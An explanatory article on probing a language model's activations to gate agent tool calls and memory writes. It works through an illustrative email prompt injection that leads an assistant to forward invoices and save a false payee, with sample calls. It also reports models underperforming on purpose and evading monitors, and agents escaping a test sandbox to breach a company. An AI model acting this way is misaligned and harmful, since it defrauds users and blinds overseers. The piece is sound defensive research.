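# Monitoring a model's internal representations before tool calls and memory writes

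## What happens inside and around a model when an agent calls a tool or writes a memory?

Monitoring a model's internal representations before tool calls and memory writes is a proposed safety check for AI agents. A language model computes large arrays of numbers to produce each word. The monitor would read some of those numbers just before the agent does something lasting, such as sending an email or saving a note for later sessions, and the reading would influence whether the action goes ahead. The proposal combines work from two fields. Interpretability researchers have found that small statistical classifiers can recover a good deal of information from the numbers inside a model, and computer security researchers have found that text an agent merely reads can redirect what it does.

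An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. This software, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model writes, and stores the agent's memory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model together. This makes sense because a model by itself can only produce text.

### One turn of the loop

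Suppose the office manager of a small firm has an AI assistant that can read her mailbox, send email and keep notes from one session to the next. She asks it to summarise a long thread with a supplier. An outsider has got a message into that thread, and in one paragraph he tells any AI assistant reading it to forward this quarter's invoices to an address he supplies, and to remember that the supplier now takes payment into a new bank account.

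The harness first builds the prompt, which is the model's input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: a system message, tool definitions, standing instructions, a description of the working environment and finally the user's request. Software then converts this text into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model processes these tokens and generates new ones that form either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool.

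Such a request is a tool call, and it is only text in a fixed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is explicit that the model never runs anything on its own. It writes the name of a tool and a set of arguments, some other program performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. For the office manager's request the loop runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model her request and the list of tools.
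2. The model writes a call to open the thread.
3. The harness fetches the thread, appends its full text to the prompt (the outsider's paragraph included) and runs the model again.
4. The model ought now to write a summary. If it follows the outsider's paragraph instead, it writes something like the call below.
5. The harness executes the call, and the invoices leave the building.

```
{"name": "forward_email",
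 "input": {"messages": "invoices, July to September",
           "to": "(the outsider's address)"}}
```

Between steps 4 and 5, the call exists as text but has not run, so the harness can still allow, hold or refuse it. We call a moment like this a control point.

The application runs most tools in its own code, so it can check a call before executing it. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees those calls only after they have finished. Anthropic would have to check those calls itself.

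The loop can repeat many times before the user gets an answer. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the final reply one turn, and notes that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one and adds the latest call and its result. The outsider's paragraph therefore stays in the prompt for every later call, unless the harness shortens the history to save space.

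### Indirect prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and that the agent may follow as if its user had given it. The user is often the victim, whereas in a direct injection the person typing to the model is the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) presented the indirect attack and demonstrated it against real products, including the GPT-4 chat in Microsoft's Bing.

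NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through one channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them because commands and data arrive in the same string. According to Bolin, each message in the prompt is labelled with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the label doesn't block instructions in the email, because the model still has to process the email's text to summarise it. NIST's list of attacks includes making a model in an email client forward certain messages to an attacker's inbox, and NIST concludes that current defences do not give full protection.

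The call to forward the invoices is dangerous only because of where the instruction came from. If the office manager had asked the assistant to send them to her accountant, the model would have written a call of exactly the same form.

### A memory write is a call whose effect outlasts the session

The second half of the outsider's paragraph asked for something quieter. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which an agent's memory is a folder of files, and the model creates, edits and deletes them by writing tool calls. In that format the false payee would arrive as follows:

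```
{"name": "memory",
 "input": {"command": "create",
           "path": "/memories/payees.txt",
           "file_text": "Supplier is now paid into the new account ending 4471."}}
```

The harness handles this call like any other and has the same gap in which to refuse it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) points out that in some products a separate memory manager watches the conversation and does the writing. The difference is that the damage comes later. No money moves that day. Two weeks later, the office manager opens a new session and asks the assistant to pay the supplier. The assistant finds its own note and uses the new account. The office manager may have deleted the thread by then, and the note looks like any other.

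*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) identifies two conditions for the attack to cross from one session into the next. The first session must leave something in lasting storage, such as a memory, a file or a database. A later session must then load it into the prompt, since stored information has no influence on the model until it is loaded. Anthropic's memory tool makes the second condition easy to meet, because the company's API automatically adds an instruction telling the model to look through its memory folder before doing anything else. According to *MemHarmBench* (2026), the result is that an agent may keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or a preference and apply it after the original content has gone.

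So the email thread gives rise to one dangerous tool call and one dangerous memory write.

### What the model computes before it writes

Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment, drawing on the vector itself and on the vectors of the tokens before it, and adds the adjustment on. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on robot-control models of the same transformer design, writes the step as

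$$z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$$

where $z^i$ is the vector going into layer $i$ and $f^i(z^i)$ is what the layer adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call the vectors at each layer and token the model's activations. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A tool call forty tokens long takes about forty such passes.

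In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model, at 65 levels (the starting vectors and the output of each of 64 layers). Their classifier took two of these vectors joined end to end, a total of 10,240 numbers, so each vector holds 5,120. At 65 vectors per token, a 2,000-token prompt produces about 666 million numbers before the model writes anything.

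A monitor needs very few of these vectors. Each position can draw on everything before it, so the vector at the last token is a natural place to look for a summary of the whole context. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reads the last token of the input, before the model starts to write, while others wait for the last token of the finished call. The designer must also choose a layer. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, used layer 20 of 28 in a smaller Qwen model.

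### A probe turns a vector into a score

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the situation from the model's activations. The usual kind is linear:

$$\text{score} = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at the chosen layer and token, and $w$ is the list of the probe's weights, one for each number in $h$. The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. The constant $b$ shifts this total up or down, and the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

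Suppose that activations had three numbers instead of 5,120, and that the probe had the weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and the constant $b = -1$. Just before the assistant forwards the invoices, its activation vector is $h = (1.5, -0.4, 0.8)$. Then

$$w \cdot h + b = 3.0 + 0.4 + 0.4 - 1 = 2.8$$

and the sigmoid of 2.8 is 0.94. When the assistant is only about to open the next message in the thread, the vector is $(0.2, 0.6, 0.4)$. The total comes to $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.2 - 1 = -1$, for a score of 0.27.

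The probe's weights come from labelled examples. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect mistaken tool calls. They ran each model on 750 function-calling tasks, marked each call correct or incorrect, and saved the activation vector at the call's last token. They fitted $w$ and $b$ on 70% of the cases so that incorrect calls scored high and correct ones low, and kept the other 30% for testing. Training the probe does not change the model. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, so what its score means depends on how the researchers sorted them.

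### Three ways to measure a probe

To test how well a probe works, we need cases whose answers we already know. Here are ten invented cases, four unsafe and six safe. The first and seventh are the two from the calculation above.

| What the agent is about to do | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward invoices to the outsider | unsafe | 0.94 |
| Save the outsider's payee to memory | unsafe | 0.81 |
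| Delete a folder because a web page told it to | unsafe | 0.66 |
| Send contacts to an address planted in a calendar invitation | unsafe | 0.38 |
| Forward invoices to the accountant, at the user's request | safe | 0.72 |
| Save a payee that the user dictated | safe | 0.45 |
| Open the next message in the thread | safe | 0.27 |
| Search the calendar | safe | 0.20 |
| Save the user's preferred date format | safe | 0.11 |
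| Look up the weather | safe | 0.05 |

A score becomes an alarm only once someone sets a threshold. The probe and its alarm rule together form an internal-state monitor. With the threshold at 0.5, three of the four unsafe cases trigger the alarm, a detection rate of 75%. One of the six safe cases (the invoices for the accountant) also triggers it, a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the monitor miss more unsafe cases. At 0.75 there are no false alarms, but the monitor catches only half of the unsafe cases. Catching all four requires a threshold below 0.38, and then a third of the safe cases trigger the alarm.

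The third measure, AUROC, doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Four unsafe and six safe cases make 24 pairs. The two top-scoring unsafe cases score higher than all six safe ones, the deleted folder scores higher than five, and the calendar invitation scores higher than four. That gives 21 pairs out of 24, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Anything under 0.5 means the probe tends to score safe cases higher than unsafe ones.

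In the experiment by Yeats and colleagues, probes on most of the models had AUROCs above 0.80 at most layers. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with around 8 billion, and the middle and later layers worked best. This is decent evidence that activations at the end of a call carry information about whether the call is right. However, the tasks were short and clean, and the errors were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong argument value, with no attacker involved.

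An AUROC also needs a baseline for comparison. Sun and Kazakov trained a probe on a retail customer service agent to detect whether the output of one tool call fed into a later one, and it reached 0.869. The probe had far more weights than there were examples, so it could in principle have fitted noise. To check, they repeated the procedure 500 times with shuffled labels, and the best run reached only 0.565. But a classifier that used only the order and number of the calls scored 0.792, so most of the probe's improvement over chance could be achieved without access to the model's internal representations.

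They then overwrote the model's activation vectors at the earlier call with vectors from a different run. The probe's later reading shifted towards that other run, but the agent still called the same tool. A probe can accurately read information from a model's activations even if that information doesn't drive the model's next action.

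## Why read the model's internal state at these points in particular?

People monitor an agent so that they can step in when it goes wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the word monitorability for how well an overseer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can prevent harm when a detection triggers an automatic safeguard or a human review. A probe's score would be one more piece of evidence of this kind. The case for taking that score just before tool calls and memory writes rests on five premises:

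1. Tool calls and memory writes are where the model's text turns into a lasting effect.
2. They are few compared with the tokens the model processes.
3. A check made before the action runs can still prevent the harm.
4. The model has already computed the activations, so reading them costs little.
5. The visible text may be missing, sanitised or unfaithful.

Premises 1 to 3 would justify checking at these moments with any monitor, including one that reads only text. The argument for reading activations in particular depends on the fact that it takes little compute and on the weaknesses of the text.

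### Where text takes effect

Nothing happens to the office manager's invoices until the harness runs a tool call, and more and more calls can do this sort of damage. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They also describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending the agent an email, without the user clicking on anything.

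The premise has exceptions. The assistant's final reply also has consequences, because a person reads it. If the summary says that the supplier has changed banks, the office manager may pay the wrong account by hand, without any tool call. Some calls that look harmless can also leak information. For example, a web search sends its query to someone else's server, and the query could contain an account number. So a designer can't limit the check to tools with names like "send" or "pay", and the final reply needs its own check.

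### How many checks a task needs

In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), an agent worked in a customer-management web application, and a monitor read its activations before every browser action. The 173 valid runs produced 2,237 checks, or about 13 per run. If each action took forty tokens to write, checking at every token would have meant more than 500 checks per run, not counting any reasoning tokens.

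Fewer checks are better mainly because each check could raise a false alarm and interrupt a harmless task. People also have to deal with the alarms, and Srikumar and Nguyen point to corporate security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of analysts experience burnout. Checking only before tool calls and memory writes could still mean hundreds of checks for one request, because Bolin says a single turn of a coding agent could contain hundreds of tool calls.

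If reading activations takes almost no compute, as claimed, then saving compute is no reason to ignore the other tokens. A designer could score every token and have the harness act on the scores only when a call is waiting. The control point is special because the harness has to choose what to do there.

### Whether the check comes in time

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach to oversight. In practice, much monitoring happens after the agent has acted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later ran its improved monitors on the recorded behaviour. According to *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso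 Hugging Face* (Diario TI, 2026), they raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody has published an independent validation of OpenAI's reconstruction.

An alert within 30 minutes is fast enough for an attack that takes more than a day, but far too slow for a single email, which is sent as soon as the harness runs the call. OpenAI's reviewing model reads the company's internal coding traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its history, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. By the end of a turn, every call in it has already run. When an action does its damage in one step, the harness has to hold the call until the monitor returns a result, and the control point is the last place where it can do that.

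Stopping an action in time doesn't always leave the user better off. A false alarm, like the one on the invoices for the accountant, holds up work the user asked for. Gao cites earlier work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could still lower an agent's success rate once its verdicts triggered interventions. His own experiments didn't measure the benefit of intervening. A check before the call can prevent harm, but whether it does more good than harm depends on its error rates and on how serious each kind of error is.

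### What the reading costs

The model computes its activations whether or not anyone reads them. Gao measured the delay and memory use from copying them out of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. With one request at a time, he detected no added delay to a pass through the model, which takes about 26 milliseconds. With eight requests at once, the added delay was 0.067%. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on input length.

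These figures leave out the probe's own computation, but a linear probe needs very little. It performs 5,120 multiplications on a vector of 5,120 numbers, while a model with 32 billion weights performs roughly 32 billion multiplications for every token.

A language model acting as an external classifier has to process the text from scratch. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for policy violations and at first raised computing costs by 23%. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share it flagged. Probes are well suited to be the light check. The January 2026 highlights in the research newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* include probes that catch jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and cost orders of magnitude less than language-model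 classifiers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use cascades of checks that start with a probe.

The probe saves this much compute only when compared with a large text monitor. A small classifier that counts words and character sequences also uses almost no compute, and it needs no access to the model. Someone must also collect labelled examples for the probe and retest it when the model changes.

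### What the written text leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An external classifier can read it along with the tool call. In July 2025, a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organizations described this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a unique opportunity for safety, and warned that it might be fragile.

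Early evidence was encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test that gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" while reasoning. Most of the more than 13 models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long chains of thought. A model that fails at this would presumably also struggle to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning.

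OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed it 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning, so a monitor that depends on the chain of thought would have had nothing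 to read.

OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found no sign of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, records a drop on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests even without those instructions, and monitorability fell further when researchers told Astra to evade. Taylor and colleagues, who track these properties in AISI's pre-release testing of frontier models, also conclude that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

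A model's design may also make its reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers more than once, so more of the computation can happen between one written token and the next. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in a form that people can't read at all.

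A monitor that reads text can also miss problems simply because the text is incomplete. It might receive a summary of the reasoning, or a log with private details removed. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the records of an agent's work are often spread across several companies that don't share them.

Written reasoning has become harder to trust, which is a good reason to want a second source of evidence, and OpenAI itself concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. This doesn't show that probes work, because activations are no easier to interpret as a result. UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* report of May 2026 judged that emerging methods were not yet mature enough to make up for the expected losses. Written reasoning also remains valuable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions,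 and that frontier models were in general still monitorable, though imperfectly.

The reason for reading internal state is also weaker for indirect prompt injection than for a model that misbehaves on its own. An assistant that mistakes the outsider's paragraph for a legitimate instruction may well write in its reasoning that it will forward the invoices as requested.

### The information ceiling

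There is a theoretical objection to the whole idea, and it is a strong one. The activations contain nothing that wasn't already in the model's input. Gao states this as a proposition. Let $O$ be everything an observer can see at the moment of the check, including any reasoning the model has already written. Let $A$ be the activations, and let $Y$ be what we want to predict, for example whether the agent will carry out the planted instruction. If $O$ includes the model's full input, the model computes $A$ from $O$ by a fixed procedure:

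$$A = f_\theta(O)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. It follows that

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The expression on the left is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much our uncertainty about $Y$ would shrink if we learned $A$ when we already knew $O$. In terms of entropy $H$, the standard measure of uncertainty, it is

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = H(Y \mid O) - H(Y \mid O, A)$$

Once we know $O$, $A$ can take only one value. Learning $A$ rules nothing out, so the two terms on the right are equal and their difference is zero.

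The second part of the proposition is about decisions. Any alarm rule $h$ that uses the activations can be rewritten as $h(f_\theta(O))$, which uses only the input. An observer who has the full input and no limit on the rules available can therefore do at least as well as any probe. For example, the observer could run a copy of the model on the email thread, apply the same probe, and get the same 0.94 that the monitor got for the forwarded invoices. The same is true for a looped Transformer, because its extra computation is still a fixed function of the input.

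For the same reason, a probe cannot fully predict how a run will end. Software picks each token partly at random, so two runs with identical text up to the check can end differently. Their activations at that point are identical, so the probe must give them the same score. Gao ran each of 82 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, up to ten times. In 31 cases, some attempts carried out the attacker's goal and others did not. Some of those attempts may already have diverged before the check, but where they hadn't, a probe could not have told them apart.

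One reply is that no real observer is ideal. The number 8,633, for example, completely determines its two prime factors, so in the formula's sense they add no information, but most people would still be glad to be told that they are 89 and 97. The model has likewise already done a great deal of computation on the email thread, and a probe can use the results with a few thousand weights and perhaps a few hundred labelled examples. A text classifier may need much more data or computing to reach the same prediction. Gao accepts that finite probes can be useful in this way, but says that researchers who claim a probe needs less data or computing have to compare it with a text monitor given the same resources. His own experiments did not make that comparison. Adding activations improved detection in two of his four settings, but gave no reliable improvement in the two with tool-using agents.

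The other reply is that some observers don't see all of $O$. If the monitor gets the tool call without the chain of thought, or a log without the email, then $A$ is no longer a function of what it sees, and the activations can contain information it doesn't have. This is correct, but its use is limited because whoever can read the activations is running the model, and normally has the full input as well. A customer who sees only part of the text usually can't see the activations either. The reply applies best where an operator can't share the text with the monitor, for example because of privacy, but can share a score computed from the activations.

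So the argument supports reading activations as a way to get information earlier or with less computation, though that information is in principle available from the full input. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its call, at 26 milliseconds each, a probe on the last input token produces its score 26 seconds before the call is complete. The harness could refuse the call just as well at the end, but the early score saves time and computation, and it comes when less of the model's behaviour is settled.

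This argument does not support the stronger claim that a probe gives access to the model's hidden intent, because the probe's score still depends on how researchers labelled the training cases. Gao states explicitly that even a probe that improves on a text monitor would not show privileged information or hidden intent.

OpenAI's use of probes fits the modest version. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes are the first of four layers, followed by a model that reviews the text and two stages of investigation. OpenAI tunes the probes to miss as little as possible and accepts false alarms because the reviewing model can filter them out. It also sends that model a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag because, Diario TI reports, the company is still testing whether the probes catch kinds of misbehaviour it doesn't yet know about.

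## How is such a check built and run, step by step?

The activations exist only on the inference server, which runs the model, while a separate program, the harness, controls whether a tool call runs. For a probe's score to stop a call, the server must copy out the activations and send them, or a score computed from them, to the harness before the call runs.

The work goes in this order:

1. Decide which actions the harness will stop and check.
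2. Decide at what moment to read the model.
3. Capture the activations from the exact input that led to the action.
4. Choose a layer and one or more tokens, and combine the vectors if there are several.
5. Fit a readout, such as a probe, on recorded runs whose outcomes are known.
6. In use, score each new action, then allow it, hold it for review or refuse it.

### Where the harness can step in

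The coding agents Cursor and Claude Code already have a suitable place for the check, a feature called hooks that was added in late 2025. According to *ADR* (2026), which describes a security system for companies' agents, each hook is a separate program that exchanges structured messages with the agent and can observe, modify or block what it does. *ADR* used hooks to search prompts for passwords and keys. A hook could also enforce a probe's verdict, but the inference server would have to supply the score because the hook works on text.

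The separate check on the agent's replies can matter a great deal. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* describes experiments where one AI agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret that its operator had told it to keep. In the development runs with Qwen3-32B, 44% of the leaks were in the agent's ordinary reply at the end of its turn, which a filter on tool calls does not check.

### Three moments for taking the reading

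In the email example, the harness has just added the supplier thread to the prompt, and the model will eventually write a call to forward the invoices. A monitor could read the activations at three moments:

| Reading moment | Text that exists | Text that doesn't exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| After untrusted content arrives | The office manager's request, the tool definitions and the thread, including the outsider's paragraph | Any reasoning about the thread, and the call |
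| Before the tool is selected | All of that, plus any reasoning the model has written | The tool's name and arguments |
| After the call is written but before it runs | All of that, plus the complete call with the outsider's address | The result of the call |

If the model acts on the thread immediately, without writing any reasoning, the reading taken when the content arrives comes at almost the same point as the reading before tool selection. The readings before and after tool selection are still distinct. If the model opens three more messages first, the reading on arrival and the reading before selection are several steps apart.

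A monitor has the most information once the model has generated the tool call, but so does a much simpler check. Sinha found that, at that point, a rule comparing the proposed tool with a list of unsafe ones trivially caught unsafe calls. A probe is more useful there for errors that are hard to write a rule for, such as the wrong argument values in the experiment by Yeats and colleagues.

An earlier reading has to be a forecast, and forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* reports results for Qwen3-32B, with every reading taken at the last token of the prompt. The AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the call about to be written would leak the secret, 0.75 for whether the next call would leak it, and 0.53, barely better than chance, for whether the run would ever leak it.

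The system can save the vector from the last prompt token on every run, in case the model then makes a call worth checking. This takes little memory, since a vector of 5,120 numbers at two bytes each is about 10 kilobytes.

### Why the input has to be exact

Researchers often fit probes on stored logs, so they have to run the model again to obtain its activations. The prompt they rebuild may differ from the one the agent received. For example, the log might lack the tool definitions, or someone might have removed private details from the emails. These differences change the activations, so a probe fitted on them may fail in live use. The probe may also have learned to separate safe from unsafe cases using traces of how the researchers rebuilt the prompts.

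A rebuilt prompt that contains the proposed call is a more serious problem. Suppose we want a probe that reads the model before it selects a tool, but our logs of the unsafe runs already include the finished call to forward the invoices. The vector at the end of such a prompt reflects the outsider's address because the address is in the text. The probe would do very well in testing, but in live use it would read the model before the call existed, so the signal it had learned to detect would be missing.

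Sinha recorded what went into each prompt and found early leaks that had inflated his results. He fixed them by removing the proposed calls and any information about the attack. He also labels every activation by origin, so that vectors from the agent's exact input aren't confused with vectors from prompts rebuilt from stored fields.

The same problem arises with written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), researchers gave models their own earlier reasoning and tested whether a probe could detect a particular step in it. They note that success can't distinguish what the model computes from what it merely reads, since the step is part of the input. During generation, they also overwrote the part of the activations that the probe uses and checked whether the output changed.

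*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a careful capture procedure. The researchers fixed one exact version of Google's Gemma 4 31B and recorded 62 vectors at the last token before its answer. From these they recomputed the model's scores for every possible next token. The scores could deviate by at most 0.25, and the model's choice between two answers had to stay the same. Each capture also included 20 repeat runs that had to match bit for bit.

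A live monitor can avoid most of this work if the server copies the vectors during the run that produces the call. It still has to match each vector to the right prompt. The harness can confirm the match with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text.

### Choosing the layer, the token and the pooling

There is no standard layer to read. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tried every layer of nine open models, and the best layer ranged from 2 in a Mistral model to 53 in a Qwen model. Sinha compared four depths in a preliminary test and found that all four ranked cases well, though the thresholds drifted when he moved to different cases. Whoever picks the layer should use only the training runs, because picking the one with the best test result makes the probe look better than it is.

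The choice of token is more constrained, because a vector can reflect only its own token and the ones before it. If the assistant had loaded the invoices before it opened the supplier thread, the vectors at the invoice tokens would be the same whether or not the outsider had planted his paragraph in the thread. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, make this point about passwords and other credentials, and they read positions after both the secret and the request.

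If the monitor reads several tokens, it has to combine their totals into one score, which is called pooling. Suppose the probe's totals at four tokens, before the sigmoid, are −2, −2, 3 and −2. Their average is −0.75, for a score of 0.32, while the maximum is 3, for a score of 0.95. Taking the maximum catches a short burst of high totals that averaging would dilute, but the longer the text, the more likely it is that one harmless token will set off the alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* uses the maximum over a model's private reasoning, and other systems average over a fixed window.

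The designer can also ask the model a question and read its activations at the end of the question. A server stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, so it doesn't have to recompute them. The method in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) copies this store, adds a short instruction to the copy, reads the activations there and discards the copy. The agent continues from the original. The vector now comes from an input the agent never acts on, so the designer has to add the same instruction when fitting the probe.

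### Fitting a readout

The next step is to collect recorded runs, label each by what happened, and fit a classifier, such as a probe, that separates the groups. If the groups are attacked and clean runs, the probe may detect only that an attack is present.

A probe can also tell the two groups apart by differences in how the researchers made them. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) concerns agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A probe detected instructions drawn onto the screen with an AUROC of 0.998, but follow-up tests were consistent with the probe responding to superficial features, such as the amount of text on the screen. When the instructions were in the web page's underlying code, the AUROC was only 0.705.

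The researcher should keep related runs together when splitting the data. If five versions of one email task are in the training set and a sixth is in the test set, the probe may just recognise the task. When Sinha kept all cases from each user task on the same side of the split, the AUROC of one of his probes fell from 0.853 to 0.795.

The simplest readout is the nearest centroid. It averages the vectors of the unsafe training cases, does the same for the safe ones, and checks which average a new vector is closer to. Suppose the unsafe average is $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$ and the safe average is $(0.3, 0.5, 0.8)$. The vector just before the assistant forwards the invoices, $(1.5, -0.4, 0.8)$, is 0.5 away from the unsafe average and 1.5 away from the safe one. One way to turn the distances into a score is

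$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{d_{\text{safe}} + d_{\text{unsafe}}} = \frac{1.5}{1.5 + 0.5} = 0.75$$

The centroid method treats every number in the vector as equally important. A logistic probe, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, can learn to give little weight to numbers that vary for irrelevant reasons. Sinha tested how well each method predicted which runs would end in an unsafe call, using only runs that contained an attack. The centroid method had an AUROC of 0.763 and the logistic probe 0.853. Researchers usually penalise large weights to keep the more flexible logistic probe from fitting noise.

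Neither method explains its score. A sparse autoencoder tries to help with this. It is a small network that re-expresses an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each position in the list is a feature, and people can inspect the texts on which a feature is largest and give it a label such as "password creation". The encoding step is

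$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned and $\phi$ is a function that helps keep most of the features at zero. The designer then fits a linear probe on $z$ instead of $h$.

### Probes for tool need and tool risk

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to build two probes that read a model before each step. The Tool-Need probe predicts whether the step requires a tool, and the Tool-Risk probe predicts whether the next tool action is low, medium or high risk. They applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

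They took multi-step tasks from an NVIDIA function-calling dataset. For each step, they rebuilt the context up to the decision, leaving out the step's own output, and took the label from the action the dataset records as correct. They assigned risk by keywords in the tool's name. Lookups and searches were low risk, creating a file was medium, and logging in, sending an email or running a command was high. They then averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens, in six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma, before converting them to features.

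| Held-out result | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Need accuracy, sparse features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool-Need accuracy, raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Tool-Risk accuracy, sparse features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Tool-Risk accuracy, raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Share of steps that were low risk | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The last row comes from the counts for the sparse-feature test, and it makes the risk results much less impressive, because always answering "low" would score within two percentage points of the sparse-feature probes. The probes are useful for catching the few high-risk steps. On GPT-OSS, the probe found 49 of 69 and rated 17 of the other 20 low. On Gemma, it found 61 of 89. The paper's main table gives macro-F1, which weights the three risk levels equally, as 0.64 and 0.62, but the paper's detailed counts give 0.70 and 0.67, which agree with the appendix.

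Converting to sparse features also lowered accuracy on all of these measures. Tatsat and Shater accept this and argue that the features are worth having because a reviewer can inspect them. The strongest Tool-Risk features on Gemma had easily understood labels about usernames, passwords and logging in. These labels also suggest that the probe responds largely to the subject of the conversation, and many conversations about passwords are harmless.

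An ablation test set the most important features to zero and reran the probe on ten steps per model. Removing ten features from the GPT-OSS probe reversed four of the ten Tool-Need predictions and changed the predicted probability by 0.43 on average. On Gemma, removing 200 features reversed only one of ten. Removing random features had a negligible effect. The test shows which features the probe depends on, but not whether those features cause the model to call a tool, because the model ran unchanged.

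The Tool-Need probe seems to track what the task requires more than what the model is about to do. When GPT-OSS made its own decisions in 760 held-out episodes, it skipped 34.2% of the tool calls it should have made. The probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions, close to the 74% it flagged among all steps that required a tool in the main test. This makes it useful for catching omissions, but a gate against unwanted calls needs a signal about the call the model is going to make.

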